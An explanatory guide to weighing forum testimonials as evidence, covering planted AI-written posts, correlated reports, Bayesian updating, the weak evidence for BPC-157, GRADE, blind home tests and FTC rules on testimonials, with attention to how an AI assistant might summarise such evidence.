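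Facts about accounts, dates and links are more useful than style for spotting planted posts. Stanley, a blogger, examined a website that looked like a busy forum for peptide buyers and concluded that every post on the thread he opened was AI-generated. *The sloppification of peptides* (Stanley, 2026) gives evidence that includes exactly five posts in every thread, 985 threads dated before the site's address was registered, and 10% of posts dated before their supposed authors joined. Moving a forum or importing an old archive might explain the odd dates, but not the five posts in every thread. The site also sent readers to an "independent" testing company, and the two web addresses were registered 13 minutes apart.

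The signs below are worth checking on any forum. Each has an innocent explanation, and good error rates for them are hard to find.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new account that posts only about the wristband | A buyer joined to ask about it | Whether the account ever discusses anything else |
| The same unusual phrase in many posts | Members copied it from the packaging or each other | Whether the phrase appears on the seller's website |
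| A named seller when nobody asked where to buy | Members like to recommend shops | Whether the same accounts keep naming that seller |
| A discount code or referral link | Ordinary customers often get these | Whether the writer earns something from a sale |
| A burst of praise within a few days | A large delivery, a sale or a news story | Whether something happened that week |
| Dates that cannot be right | The forum moved or imported an archive | Whether the forum announced a move |

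A long posting history is only mildly reassuring, given what the r/Biohackers moderators described. Discount codes are the easiest sign to act on, because a writer who shares one has a reason to praise the product even if everything in the post is true.

The assistant should disclose suspicious posts rather than quietly delete them and present the others as clean. If 25 of the 340 favourable posts contain a discount code, it can report the result with and without them. With them, 340 of 400 posts are favourable, or 85%. Without them, 315 of 375 are, or 84%. The difference is small, but a reader should still know that some of the writers may profit from a sale. The assistant should also avoid calling any member a fake, since it will often be wrong.

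Complaints need the same checks, because a rival can plant them. Meng and colleagues found that people are especially likely to accept fake negative reviews as real.

### Counting independent reports

Posts that partly share a source are worth more than one report but fewer than their number suggests. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent reports they are worth. Suppose there are *n* reports whose errors are equally large, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*. Averaging independent reports divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by *n*. With correlated reports, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be with independent ones. The *effective number* of reports, meaning the number of independent reports that would give an equally precise average, is therefore:

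*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 340 posts and a correlation of 0.1, that is 340 ÷ 34.9, or about 10.

| Correlation between posts | Effective number of 340 posts |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 340 |
| 0.01 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between posts matters a lot when there are many of them. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that the effective number of independent posts can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation. If *r* is 0.1, the limit is 10, so another 3,000 posts of the same kind would add almost nothing.

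The formula is only a rough guide. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits it to Clemen and Winkler and notes that it assumes errors follow a bell curve. The paper also gives exact values for simple yes-or-no reports. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent reports when the correlation was 0.3, and 1.3 when it was 0.6, while the formula gives 1.9 and 1.4.

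A simpler rule is to count each source once, but this can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues tested this rule on four recent AI models with 2,976 small puzzles. Each puzzle had two sources with three reports apiece, each report was right 65% of the time, and the models were told how strongly the reports depended on each other. When reports from the same source erred independently, telling the models to count each source once made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, even though both followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the reports were exact copies, the instruction improved the answers of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which had been overcounting them.

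An assistant should therefore remove exact copies and repeat posts by the same person, but keep reports from different buyers who read the same sales page. It will rarely know how correlated those reports are, so it can't give a precise effective number. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, but even independent posts can lean positive because people who improve are more likely to write them.

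Asking several assistants does not solve the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI agents that share a model family or a set of documents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. If three assistants have all read the same wristband threads, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the threads themselves.

### How far the forum should change an opinion

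Someone who doubted the wristband before reading the forum now has to decide how much less to doubt it. The *prior probability* is how likely a claim was before considering the evidence in hand. The *likelihood ratio* is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way to write a probability. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because the claim is true in one case for every 19 in which it is false.

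Applying the rule to each post as if the posts were independent can produce far too much confidence. Suppose each of the 340 favourable posts is only 1.1 times as likely if the wristband works as if it doesn't. For independent posts the ratios multiply, and 1.1^340 is about 1.2 × 10^14. Someone who gave the wristband a one-in-a-million chance of working would end up with odds of about 100 million to 1 in its favour. This is absurd, since people would write many of the same posts about a useless wristband.

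The 60 unfavourable posts reduce the figure, but not enough. If 85% of posts are favourable when the wristband works, a ratio of 1.1 for each favourable post means that about 77% are favourable when it does not. Each unfavourable post then has a ratio of 0.66, and all 400 posts still favour the wristband by about 1,800 to 1. Counting the 340 favourable posts as only ten independent reports gives a more sensible ratio of about 2.6, but this leaves out the unfavourable posts and depends on a guess about how correlated the posts are.

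Treating the whole forum as one piece of evidence is safer. The assistant then estimates how likely such an enthusiastic forum would be if the wristband worked and if it did not. Suppose the estimates are 90% and 60%. The second figure is high because sore knees often improve anyway, people who improve are more likely to post, and sellers can add their own posts. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5.

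If 1,000 products like this one each had a 5% prior probability of working, we would expect 50 to work, and 45 of those to have an enthusiastic forum. Of the 950 that don't work, 570 would also have one. So 45 of the 615 products with enthusiastic forums would work, or about 7%. With a prior of 30%, the same calculation gives about 39%.

Nobody has measured the 60%, so it is worth trying other values.

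| Chance of such a forum if the wristband does nothing | Likelihood ratio | A 5% prior becomes | A 30% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 14% | 56% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7% | 39% |
| 85% | 1.06 | 5% | 31% |

Finding signs of planted posts should move the assistant toward the bottom row. If sellers can plant posts, an enthusiastic forum is easier to produce than it seemed, so the enthusiasm is weaker evidence that the wristband works. The signs don't show that the wristband fails, because sellers can also plant posts about good products.

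On the same figures, a lack of enthusiasm would be more informative. If 90% of working products and 60% of useless ones have such a forum, then 10% of working products and 40% of useless ones do not. An assistant that found 50,000 buyers and little praise should multiply the odds that the product works by 0.25, which lowers a 30% prior to about 10%.

Once an assistant has counted a forum as evidence, it should not count the forum's ten most moving posts, or a magazine article that quotes them, as additional evidence. But it should separately judge a post with information that the forum's general mood does not capture, such as a careful record of stopping and restarting the product.

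### Choosing a prior

The best starting point is usually how similar products have done in tests. For the wristband, that means other bracelets sold for pain. The Q-Ray did no better than a dummy bracelet, and trials of magnetic bracelets gave mixed results, so a prior of about 5% seems reasonable. The assistant can then adjust for how the product is supposed to work. An elastic knee sleeve at least acts on the joint that hurts, so 30% might be fair.

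People can disagree about what to compare the wristband with. A seller would rather compare it with physiotherapy than with other bracelets. No formula settles this, but the assistant can say which comparison it used and check whether another would change the answer. It also needs to specify which claim it is assessing, because "some wearers feel better" is almost certainly true, while "the wristband relieves knee pain better than an identical dummy" is much less likely.

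The prior must also come from outside the forum. If an assistant starts at 30% because "so many people swear by it" and then updates on the forum's posts, it counts the same posts twice.

Enthusiasts may object that this approach uses circular reasoning against new ideas. If an assistant rates a product by how well it fits what is already known, anything truly new will start with a low score, which will then become a reason to dismiss the evidence for it. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. Many specialists thought this very unlikely, but it turned out to be true.

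I think the objection is right about some uses of priors. A prior of zero would be dogmatic, because no evidence could raise it. Reporting a low prior as though it were a test result would also be wrong. It is fair to say that nobody has tested the wristband and that similar products have failed, but not that it has been debunked. If everyone assumes an idea is hopeless, nobody may pay for the test that could vindicate it.

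But priors are unavoidable. Someone who claims to have none and believes whatever the forum suggests is in effect giving every product a high prior, even the implausible network cable. A good idea can still overcome a low prior if the evidence is strong enough. Marshall and Warren convinced sceptics because trials showed that ulcers were much less likely to return when antibiotics had cleared the bacterium.

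A sound trial can move opinion much further than a forum. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16. If someone started with a 5% prior that the wristband works, one such result would raise it to 46%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 93%. Someone who started at 30% would reach 87% and then 99%. Reading all 400 posts would bring the same two people only to 7% and 39%.

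## Finding tests and grading them

An assistant cannot run a trial of the wristband, but somebody may already have. The forum is a poor place to look for one, because fans have more reason to link to favorable studies than unfavorable ones.

### Where to look

The assistant should first find out what researchers call the product. Studies rarely use trade names, so it needs the ingredient or mechanism, the dose, the way people take it and the condition they take it for. A search can easily miss relevant studies, as with BPC-157, a peptide that people inject or swallow for injuries and gut trouble. Scientists at the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found one randomized trial of it, in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The trial used the name PL 14736, and its results appeared only in a summary for a 2005 medical meeting. *BPC-157 as an Investigational Peptide Therapeutic*, a 2026 appraisal,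 omits this trial, counting three published human studies and no randomized trials.

The best thing to find is a *systematic review*, in which researchers search for every study of a question by a stated method and judge the quality of each. *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* (Gounder, 2026) cites one on BPC-157 for injuries that found three human studies with 30 people in all. The assistant should check a review's date, whether it addresses the user's question, and its arithmetic. For example, the 2026 appraisal gives a study of two people about an 86% chance of detecting a side effect that affects one person in ten, but the correct figure is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

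Trial registers, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, list studies that researchers have started, including those they never published. One entry describes a safety trial of BPC-157 that began in 2015 with 42 healthy volunteers. According to *Multifunctionality and Possible Medical Application of the BPC 157 Peptide*, the researchers cancelled the submission of their results in 2016. The results may have been bad, or the money may have run out. Either way, the published record is incomplete, and someone who reads only journals would not know that.

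Regulators publish warnings, recalls and assessments of evidence. An assistant should keep what a regulator allows separate from what its scientists found, because the two can differ widely, as they do for BPC-157. FDA staff advised against letting pharmacies *compound* it, or prepare it for individual patients. In July 2026 the agency's outside advisers voted 8 to 6 in favour, with one abstention, as RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* reported. Gounder notes that the FDA had named eight new advisers a few weeks earlier, six of them with ties to the wellness industry. In October, HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) announced that the health department did not intend to act against pharmacies that compound any of six peptides, including BPC-157, while the FDA works on its rules. Steinzor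 (2026), in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*, points out that the policy came from the health secretary's office and not from the FDA.

None of this is evidence that BPC-157 works. The department told Gounder that the policy does not "establish clinical safety and effectiveness", and the FDA has still not approved the peptide for any use. Articles about the rules also go out of date quickly. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The FDA and the Unproven Peptide BPC-157* is dated November 2026 but describes the position in early October, before the new policy. Rennie (2026), in *Is BPC-157 Legal Now?*, found on 24 November that two telehealth companies had just launched peptide ranges but neither was selling any of the six.

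Independent laboratories can show whether a product contains what its label claims. Gounder describes an analysis of about 6,400 peptide samples that buyers and sellers sent to a testing lab. More than a third contained a dose at least 10% above or below the label. People chose which samples to send, so the share across the whole market could be higher or lower. A good laboratory result shows that the vial contains the peptide, but not whether the peptide has any effect.

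If nobody has tested the product, the assistant can look for tests of the same ingredient or mechanism. For the wristband, these are the trials of ionized and magnetic bracelets. The further a test is from the user's situation, the less it counts. BPC-157 has dozens of encouraging animal studies, but in many of those the FDA scientists describe, the rats received the peptide before the injury or within an hour of it. Those studies count for less when the user is a runner whose tendon injury is a year old. Rats given a thousand times the dose did no better than rats given the lower dose, which is unusual for an effective drug.

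### Gadgets, cables and other goods

Hardly anyone runs clinical trials of cables or fuel additives. The tests used instead depend on whether the claim is about the product or the person using it.

Measurement can settle a claim about the product itself. Consumer organizations such as Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany run products through the same bench tests, and certification bodies check claims such as whether a water filter removes lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency has evaluated or tested more than 100 devices supposed to save petrol and has found none that significantly improved mileage. Many of those devices had satisfied customers, who had no good way to separate the device's effect from the effects of weather, traffic and their own gentler driving.

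A claim about what people see, hear or feel has to be tested on people who don't know which version they have. For the expensive network cable, an engineer would first measure the player's output with that cable and with an ordinary one. If the outputs match to well below what anyone can hear, a listening test is unnecessary. Otherwise, the next step is a blind listening test.

Sellers sometimes offer a laboratory test of a product's properties as proof that the product helps people. A laboratory can confirm that a pair of glasses blocks blue light, but only a trial with wearers can show whether the glasses ease tired eyes.

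### Evidence hierarchies and GRADE

An *evidence hierarchy* ranks types of study by how well they guard against error. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published a widely used version in 2011. For the question of whether a treatment helps, it has five levels:

1. systematic reviews of randomized trials, or of trials in single patients
2. individual randomized trials, or observational studies with a dramatic effect
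3. studies that compare treated and untreated people without assigning them by chance
4. case series, and comparisons with past patients
5. reasoning from mechanism, such as "it improves circulation, so it should help"

Forum posts have no level of their own. The closest category is the case series, in which doctors describe a series of patients who had the same treatment. Even a single case report usually gives a diagnosis, dates and test results. Most posts lack these, so an anecdote normally ranks below a case report. The exception in level 2 is for effects like the bead shooting out of a child's nose, where a comparison group would add little.

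GRADE, a system that Cochrane and many guideline writers use, rates the whole body of evidence on one outcome instead of ranking single studies. It has four ratings: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the rating for any of five reasons, and the colitis trial of BPC-157 gives them ample grounds to do so.

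| Reason to lower the rating | What it means | The BPC-157 colitis trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the study | The meeting summary gives too little detail to judge |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree with each other | There is only one study |
| Indirectness | The people, product or outcome differ from those in the question | Patients used an enema for two weeks, while sellers offer capsules and injections |
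| Imprecision | Too little data to pin the effect down | 53 patients, and a very wide range of possible effects |
| Publication bias | Studies with dull results may be missing | A later safety trial of the peptide never posted results |

Raters can also move evidence up, mostly when it comes from studies without random assignment. They do this if the effect is very large, if bigger doses produce bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The wristband posts meet none of these conditions. Their rating starts at low and drops to very low because the people who post differ from those who don't.

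The colitis trial also shows why the assistant has to read the numbers and not just the verdict. A favourable review, *Stable Gastric Pentadecapeptide BPC 157 as a Therapy and Safety Key*, correctly reports that BPC-157 produced a statistically significant fall in disease activity and the placebo did not. Scores fell by 3.2 points with the peptide, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects the data fit well) of 0.82 to 5.58. They fell by 1.6 points with the placebo, with an interval that included zero. But the trial was meant to compare the two groups, and a significant change in only one of them does not mean that they differ. The FDA scientists report a difference between the groups of 1.6 points, with an interval running from 4.84 points in the peptide's favour to 1.62 points against it.

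### Worrall, Cartwright and Stegenga

Enthusiasts who distrust clinical trials have some respectable allies in philosophy, though the allies do not lend much support to forums.

John Worrall has argued since the early 2000s that medicine overrates randomization. Defenders of randomization used to say that chance assignment balances the groups on every factor, known and unknown. Worrall replies that it does so only on average, over endless repetitions, and that any one trial is likely to be unbalanced on some factor. With 20 unrelated factors, each with a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one is 64%. His main example is ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. Survival had already risen from about 20% to about 80% when doctors ran randomized trials of it, and Worrall thinks they knew enough without the trials. In one of them, four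 of the ten babies who got the older treatment died.

Statisticians answer that a trial can be unbalanced on individual factors as long as the combined effect of all the imbalances is small compared with the effect of the treatment. The confidence interval already allows for imbalances that arise by chance. A larger British trial of ECMO, published in 1996, gives them some support. In that trial, 68% of the babies on ECMO survived, compared with 41% of the others. The benefit was clear but much smaller than the jump from 20% to 80%, though the babies in the British trial had more varied illnesses. Worrall is right that a careful comparison without randomization can be good evidence, as the matched lithium patients showed, but the wristband threads contain no comparison.

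Nancy Cartwright's criticism matters more to someone deciding what to buy. A trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in it. Whether it will work elsewhere depends on whether the other conditions it needs, which she calls support factors, are present there. She and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh did little, apparently because in many households the mother-in-law controlled the food and men did the shopping. In the same way, a 30-year-old runner with a sore tendon would learn little from a trial of the wristband in 65-year-olds with osteoarthritis. Trials in several groups can reduce this problem but not remove it. The problem is worse with anecdotes, since readers seldom know anything about the poster's diagnosis.

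Jacob Stegenga objects to ranking evidence by study design, because a hierarchy can put a sloppy randomized trial above an excellent study of another kind. He argues that even systematic reviews involve enough choices that two teams can reach opposite conclusions from similar material. GRADE's defenders reply that its five reasons for lowering a rating are meant to catch sloppy trials. Stegenga answers that GRADE still starts from the design and that its raters often disagree. Both points are fair, and they are good reasons for an assistant to give its grounds ("one trial, 53 people, two weeks") along with any grade. But Stegenga concludes more broadly that we should have less confidence in medical treatments than we do, which is no reason to trust a wristband more.

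### Four findings that assistants run together

"There is no evidence that it works" can describe either a product that nobody has tested or one that failed a test involving 25,000 people. An assistant should distinguish four situations.

**No test exists.** Pharmacies had proposed BPC-157 for tendonitis, for example, but FDA scientists found no clinical studies in patients with that condition. Strictly, the assistant knows only that a search found nothing, so it should say where it looked.

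**Tests exist but are too weak to tell.** BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis and BPC-157 for knee pain both belong here. *From Regeneration to Analgesia* describes a clinic's records of 12 patients who had the peptide injected into a painful knee, of whom 11 (92%) had relief for more than six months. That is higher than the wristband's 85%, but it has much the same weakness. There was no comparison group, and nobody used a standard scale to measure the improvement. Sources give the number of patients as 12, 16 or 17, perhaps because some count people who also received a second peptide. It would be wrong here to say either "studies show that it helps" or "studies show that it doesn't help."

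**Good tests found no effect.** Millions of people take vitamin D to protect their bones. In the VITAL trial, which reported its fracture results in 2022, researchers gave 25,871 older Americans vitamin D or a placebo for about five years. In the vitamin D group, 769 people broke bones, compared with 782 in the placebo group. The narrow confidence interval rules out a reduction in fractures of more than about 11%, which makes this a finding of no effect rather than a failure to find one. The researchers had not selected people who lacked vitamin D, so the result is weak evidence about those who do.

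**Good tests found an effect.** Semaglutide, the weight-loss injection, is a peptide too. A trial published in 2021 gave 1,961 adults either semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo. This result applies to the drug the researchers used, and a vial from an unknown seller may hold something else. Gounder describes a reporter who paid $90 in a Brooklyn shop for a vial labelled as retatrutide, another weight-loss peptide. University scientists found filler and 13 bacterial colonies in the vial, but no peptide.

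BPC-157 appears under two of these headings because each use needs its own search, and a single forum thread may discuss five uses.

### What a trial would do to the 7%

Given the forum testimony, the wristband has about a 7% chance of working, based on 45 in 615 similar products. Suppose researchers put all 615 through a trial with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false positive. The trial would pass 36 of the 45 that work and 28 or 29 of the 570 that don't. A wristband that passed would therefore have about a 56% chance of working, compared with about 1.6% for one that failed, since only nine of the roughly 550 failures would be products that work.

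The result depends heavily on how good the trial is.

| Trial | Chance the wristband works if the result is positive | If it is null |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trial: 80% power, 5% false positives | 56% | 1.6% |
| Small trial: 20% power, 5% false positives | 24% | 6.2% |
| Biased trial: 80% power, 20% false positives | 24% | 1.9% |

A null result from a small trial hardly changes the likelihood that a product works, so an assistant should not treat it as disproof. Biased trials are more common than they sound. Researchers who measure ten outcomes and report the best one, or a company that runs five trials and publishes one, will produce false positives much more often than 5% of the time. The assistant can check a trial register to see which outcome the researchers had promised to measure.

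Even after a sound positive trial, the wristband has not much better than even odds of working. An implausible product would still probably not work. If the network cable has one chance in 1,000 of improving the sound, a positive trial raises that to 1.6%. If 1,000 such products were tested, about 50 useless ones would pass by luck, along with perhaps one that works. Psychologists faced this problem in 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments, eight of which seemed to show that people can sense future events. Other researchers repeated some of the experiments and found no such effect, and many psychologists blamed their field's usual methods.

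The solution is to repeat the trials. On the same figures, a second positive trial would raise the wristband to 95%, while the cable would need three positive trials in all to reach 80%. Separate teams would have to run the trials, because a flaw in one team's method would produce the same false result each time.

### Can models grade evidence?

An assistant also has to judge the studies it finds. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 openly available models by asking them to rate the evidence for short medical claims on a four-level scale. The models that gave usable answers were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and their ratings had almost no relation to the true ones.

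The study also trained a simple statistical program on the numbers that a model computes while processing a claim, and the program picked the right grade about 47% of the time. Those numbers seem to reflect mostly how weak and strong claims tend to be worded. The study's own checks make it unlikely that the models contain an accurate measure of the evidence that they leave out of their answers. A program that used only the words in each claim did better than the one that used the models' internal numbers. And when Tayebi Arasteh trained the internal program on two grading schemes and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance.

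The test was also harder than the job an assistant faces. The models saw a one-sentence claim without the study behind it, and few experts could grade "drug X lowers blood pressure" on that basis. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials that software had sorted into quality bands. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are much more capable. The practical lesson is narrower than the headline result. An assistant should open the study instead of grading a claim from its wording, and record who was in the study, what they were compared with and how wide the confidence interval is.

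A model that has the studies may still misjudge them. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews and asked what the studies showed overall. All the models were less sceptical of poor studies than human experts were, and neither larger models nor those with built-in reasoning did reliably better.

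One remedy is to sort the evidence before the model answers. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores each medical article by study type and date, uses a model to critique its methods, and checks how closely its participants resemble the patient in question, which is roughly what Cartwright asks for. It also removes articles that conflict with the rest, unless their methods score well. On medical exam questions, the system raised the accuracy of small models by up to 11.4 percentage points compared with using unsorted articles. For the model with that largest gain, the improvement over using no articles was 5.3 points. Three of the four models did worse on one exam with unsorted articles than with none. Exam questions do not test grading directly, but this result suggests that giving a model unsorted search results can be worse than not searching.

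### Testing a product at home

When a product is cheap, harmless and untested, the user can sometimes get a better answer by testing it at home than by reading the forum. The simplest claim to test is that two things look, sound or taste different.

To test the network cable, a friend tosses a coin before each of 16 rounds and connects the expensive cable for heads or an ordinary one for tails, out of the listener's sight and without speaking. Each round, the listener writes down which cable they think it is. Someone who is guessing has a 3.8% chance of getting 12 or more right, so 12 is a reasonable pass mark. The listener must fix the number of rounds in advance, because anyone who can stop when ahead will pass too often.

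A fail rules out the dramatic difference that fans describe, but not a faint one. A person who could hear the difference 95% of the time would almost always pass. A listener who is right 60% of the time, about the rate for trained listeners in the research on high-resolution audio, would reach the passing score of 12 only 17% of the time. A pass can also be luck. If 20 forum members try this with a useless cable, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will pass, and members who pass are more likely to post their results.

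Testing a claim about pain takes longer. The wearer needs a dummy wristband that looks and feels the same as the real one, and a friend to keep the record. For each pair of weeks, the friend tosses a coin to decide which wristband comes first. The wearer rates the pain every evening, and the ratings from the first two days of each week are left out in case an effect lingers. Doctors call this a *crossover*, because the same person switches between the two. After five pairs, the friend reveals the order. If the wristband does nothing, the chance that pain is lower with the real one in all five pairs is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. The chance of that happening in four or more pairs is 19%, so that result would be weak evidence. The wearer should also guess each week which wristband they have, because the dummy is only useful if they can't tell. People in the microdosing study made their own placebos in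 a similar way.

This test works when the problem is long-standing and the product acts within days and wears off as quickly. It doesn't work for a sprain that will heal by week three, or for a pill that is supposed to prevent dementia. The result also applies only to the person who ran the test.

An assistant should not help design a home test that involves injections, unapproved drugs, or stopping or delaying a treatment that works. It should not help with tests on children, tests during pregnancy, or tests of products for symptoms that need a diagnosis, such as a hot, swollen knee. Blinding makes some of these tests more dangerous, because a person who falls ill may not know what they took. A home test also cannot show that a product is safe. The FDA scientists describe a 40-year-old woman whose skin and gums darkened after she injected a mixture, labeled for research only, of BPC-157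 and another peptide, TB-500. The same thing happened when she tried it again. The scientists thought the product was the likely cause but could not tell which peptide was responsible.

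## Applying the rules that bind advertisers

A seller may have thousands of satisfied customers but no trial to cite, and US law limits how the seller can use those customers' stories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive advertising. The law also requires *substantiation*, which means having adequate evidence for a claim before advertising it. These rules rarely bind an AI assistant, but some of the reasons for them apply to anyone who summarizes customers' stories.

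### The Q-Ray bracelet in court

The leading case concerns the Q-Ray, the "ionized" bracelet that did no better than a dummy in the Mayo Clinic trial. Its sellers ran infomercials on American cable channels from September 2000 to June 2003. The bracelets cost $49.95 to $249.95, and the FTC put net sales over that period at $87 million. The sellers promised immediate, significant or complete relief from many kinds of pain, and said that tests had proved it. The FTC sued them in May 2003.

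A federal judge in Chicago ruled against the sellers in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2008. FindLaw's *Federal Trade Commission v. QT, Inc* reproduces the appeals court's opinion, by Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook. Almost everything the sellers had said was false. Q-Rays do not exist, the bracelet was not ionized, and the "gold" version was brass. The sellers had also told customers that each bracelet remembered its first wearer and would not work for anyone else. Easterbrook pointed out that this story discouraged second-hand sales and gave the sellers an excuse when customers' friends and neighbours tried a bracelet and felt nothing.

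The trial judge had wanted at least one well-conducted, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled study, but Easterbrook did not accept that as a general rule. A seller can say that an iodine-treated bandage reduces infection without running a trial, because established science already gives good reason to expect this. Easterbrook wrote that a double-blind trial is the best test but "something less may do", since nobody should spend $1 million to verify a claim worth $10,000. The claims for the Q-Ray were supported by neither established science nor a sound test.

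That left the testimonials, which Easterbrook called "not a form of proof" because a person whose pain eased after putting on the bracelet might have had the same relief without it. He compared such a person to the man in a joke who snaps his fingers to keep elephants off a city's streets.

The sellers also tried a placebo defence. They cited a study in which "active" and "inactive" bracelets had reduced pain by the same modest amount, and argued that the bracelet worked as a placebo, which needs a customer who believes in it. Easterbrook answered that the law has no exception for "beneficial deceit". A sugar pill can produce a placebo effect for far less than $200, and a customer who trusts the bracelet may pass up an aspirin that costs a cent and works better. Easterbrook may have conceded too much by accepting that the study showed a placebo effect, since, like the Mayo Clinic trial, it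 compared only two kinds of bracelet.

Easterbrook acknowledged that a vague claim, such as that a bracelet will reduce pain without the side effects of drugs, might be true because of the placebo effect. The Q-Ray's sellers had claimed much more. The court made them give up about $16 million in profits, and an injunction barred most of their old claims. Easterbrook noted that they were still selling the bracelet with "testimonials and vaporous statements".

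### What an honest testimonial implies

FTC staff published the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* in December 2022 to explain how they apply the law. The guidance does not have the force of law, though it cites court decisions, including the Q-Ray ruling, for much of its content.

FTC staff first work out an advertisement's *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable reader takes from it, whatever the individual sentences say. They then check whether the advertiser has evidence for that message. An advertiser who quotes a customer as saying that an app cured her insomnia is also telling readers that the app treats insomnia and will probably do the same for them. Even if the customer is honest, the advertiser needs scientific evidence for that implied claim.

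Surveying customers does not solve the problem. The guidance gives the example of a supplement advertisement that accurately cites a survey in which more than 75% of customers said their memory had improved. FTC staff regard those survey responses as anecdotes, which cannot show that the supplement has any effect. The wristband's 85% figure is even weaker evidence, because nobody surveyed the buyers.

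Under the guidance, advertisers should have stronger evidence when customers cannot easily judge a claim for themselves, for instance because the condition varies naturally or the benefit could be a placebo effect, both of which apply to knee pain.

In another example, a woman truthfully says that she lost 16 pounds in eight weeks on a weight-loss supplement. In a sound trial, people taking the supplement lost an average of only four pounds more than people taking a placebo. Fine print warning that her results "are not typical" is not enough, because readers still cannot tell how much less they are likely to lose. FTC staff suggest stating in prominent type beside the quotation that people in the trial lost an average of five pounds with the supplement and one pound with the placebo.

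Cautious wording can also mislead readers. The guidance warns that readers may take "promising", "preliminary" or "pilot" as praise, and that "may" and "helps" are too vague to qualify a claim. An assistant that calls the wristband's forum reports "promising early evidence" would sound careful but still leave many readers thinking the product probably works.

The guidance's herbal tea example is the closest to a forum summary. An advertiser says that people have used the tea for centuries to aid digestion and adds, just as prominently, that no scientific evidence shows it works. FTC staff think this probably gives readers a fair idea of the evidence. But if the advertiser also quotes one customer who says the tea instantly relieves her upset stomach, her story may overwhelm the disclaimer. An assistant that quotes four delighted wristband wearers and then mentions that nobody has tested the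 wristband runs the same risk, even if every sentence is true.

For serious diseases, even a clear disclaimer may not be enough. FTC staff think an advertisement claiming that a folk remedy shrinks tumours would probably mislead readers, even with a plain statement that no scientific evidence supports this. Someone with cancer may focus on the hope it offers and delay treatment.

An advertisement can break the law by misleading a minority of its readers. Under the guidance, a disclaimer has failed if a "significant minority" still take away a misleading claim, and the FTC has found shares from 10% to 22% to be enough.

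### Testing disclaimers on readers

Two experiments for the FTC measured how many readers that might be. The smaller one, *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2003), tested 200 supplement users recruited in seven shopping malls. All had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain, and most were at least 60. One group read only a letter that praised a supplement in general terms. Five other groups read the letter and a booklet of 18 testimonials. For four of those groups, every page of the booklet had a boxed disclaimer in bold type at the bottom. The bluntest disclaimer said that the testimonials did not prove the product worked and that readers should not expect similar results.

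Of those who read the testimonials without a disclaimer, 88% said the material claimed or implied that the supplement relieves pain, compared with 18% of those who read only the letter. With the bluntest disclaimer, 79% still said so. Without a disclaimer, 79% thought the supplement would relieve pain for about half of users or more, compared with 68% with the bluntest one. Only one of the 132 people who saw any disclaimer mentioned it when asked what ideas the material conveyed.

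The groups had only about 35 people each, so a drop smaller than about 20 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The disclaimers may therefore have helped a little. The questions were also mainly about what was stated or implied in the material, so a reader who did not believe the booklet could still have answered yes.

In the larger experiment, *Effects of Consumer Testimonials*, Hastak and Mazis (2004) also asked readers for their own opinions. They interviewed 1,624 people in shopping malls in 12 places. Each person read a one-page advertisement for an invented weight-loss programme, cholesterol supplement or vending-machine business, and about 65 people read each version. In the weight-loss advertisements, five customers described losing either 24 to 36 pounds or 48 to 72 pounds. The table shows how readers responded.

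| Disclaimer | 24–36 lb ad: said it suggested new users would lose at least 24 lb | 24–36 lb ad: personally expected at least 20 lb | 48–72 lb ad: said it suggested new users would lose at least 48 lb | 48–72 lb ad: personally expected at least 20 lb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 67% | 69% | 87% |
| "Results not typical" | 75% | 66% | 55% | 83% |
| Few people's experiences, similar results unlikely | 76% | 64% | 48% | 81% |
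| The average user loses about 10 lb in three months | 38% | 46% | 15% | 42% |

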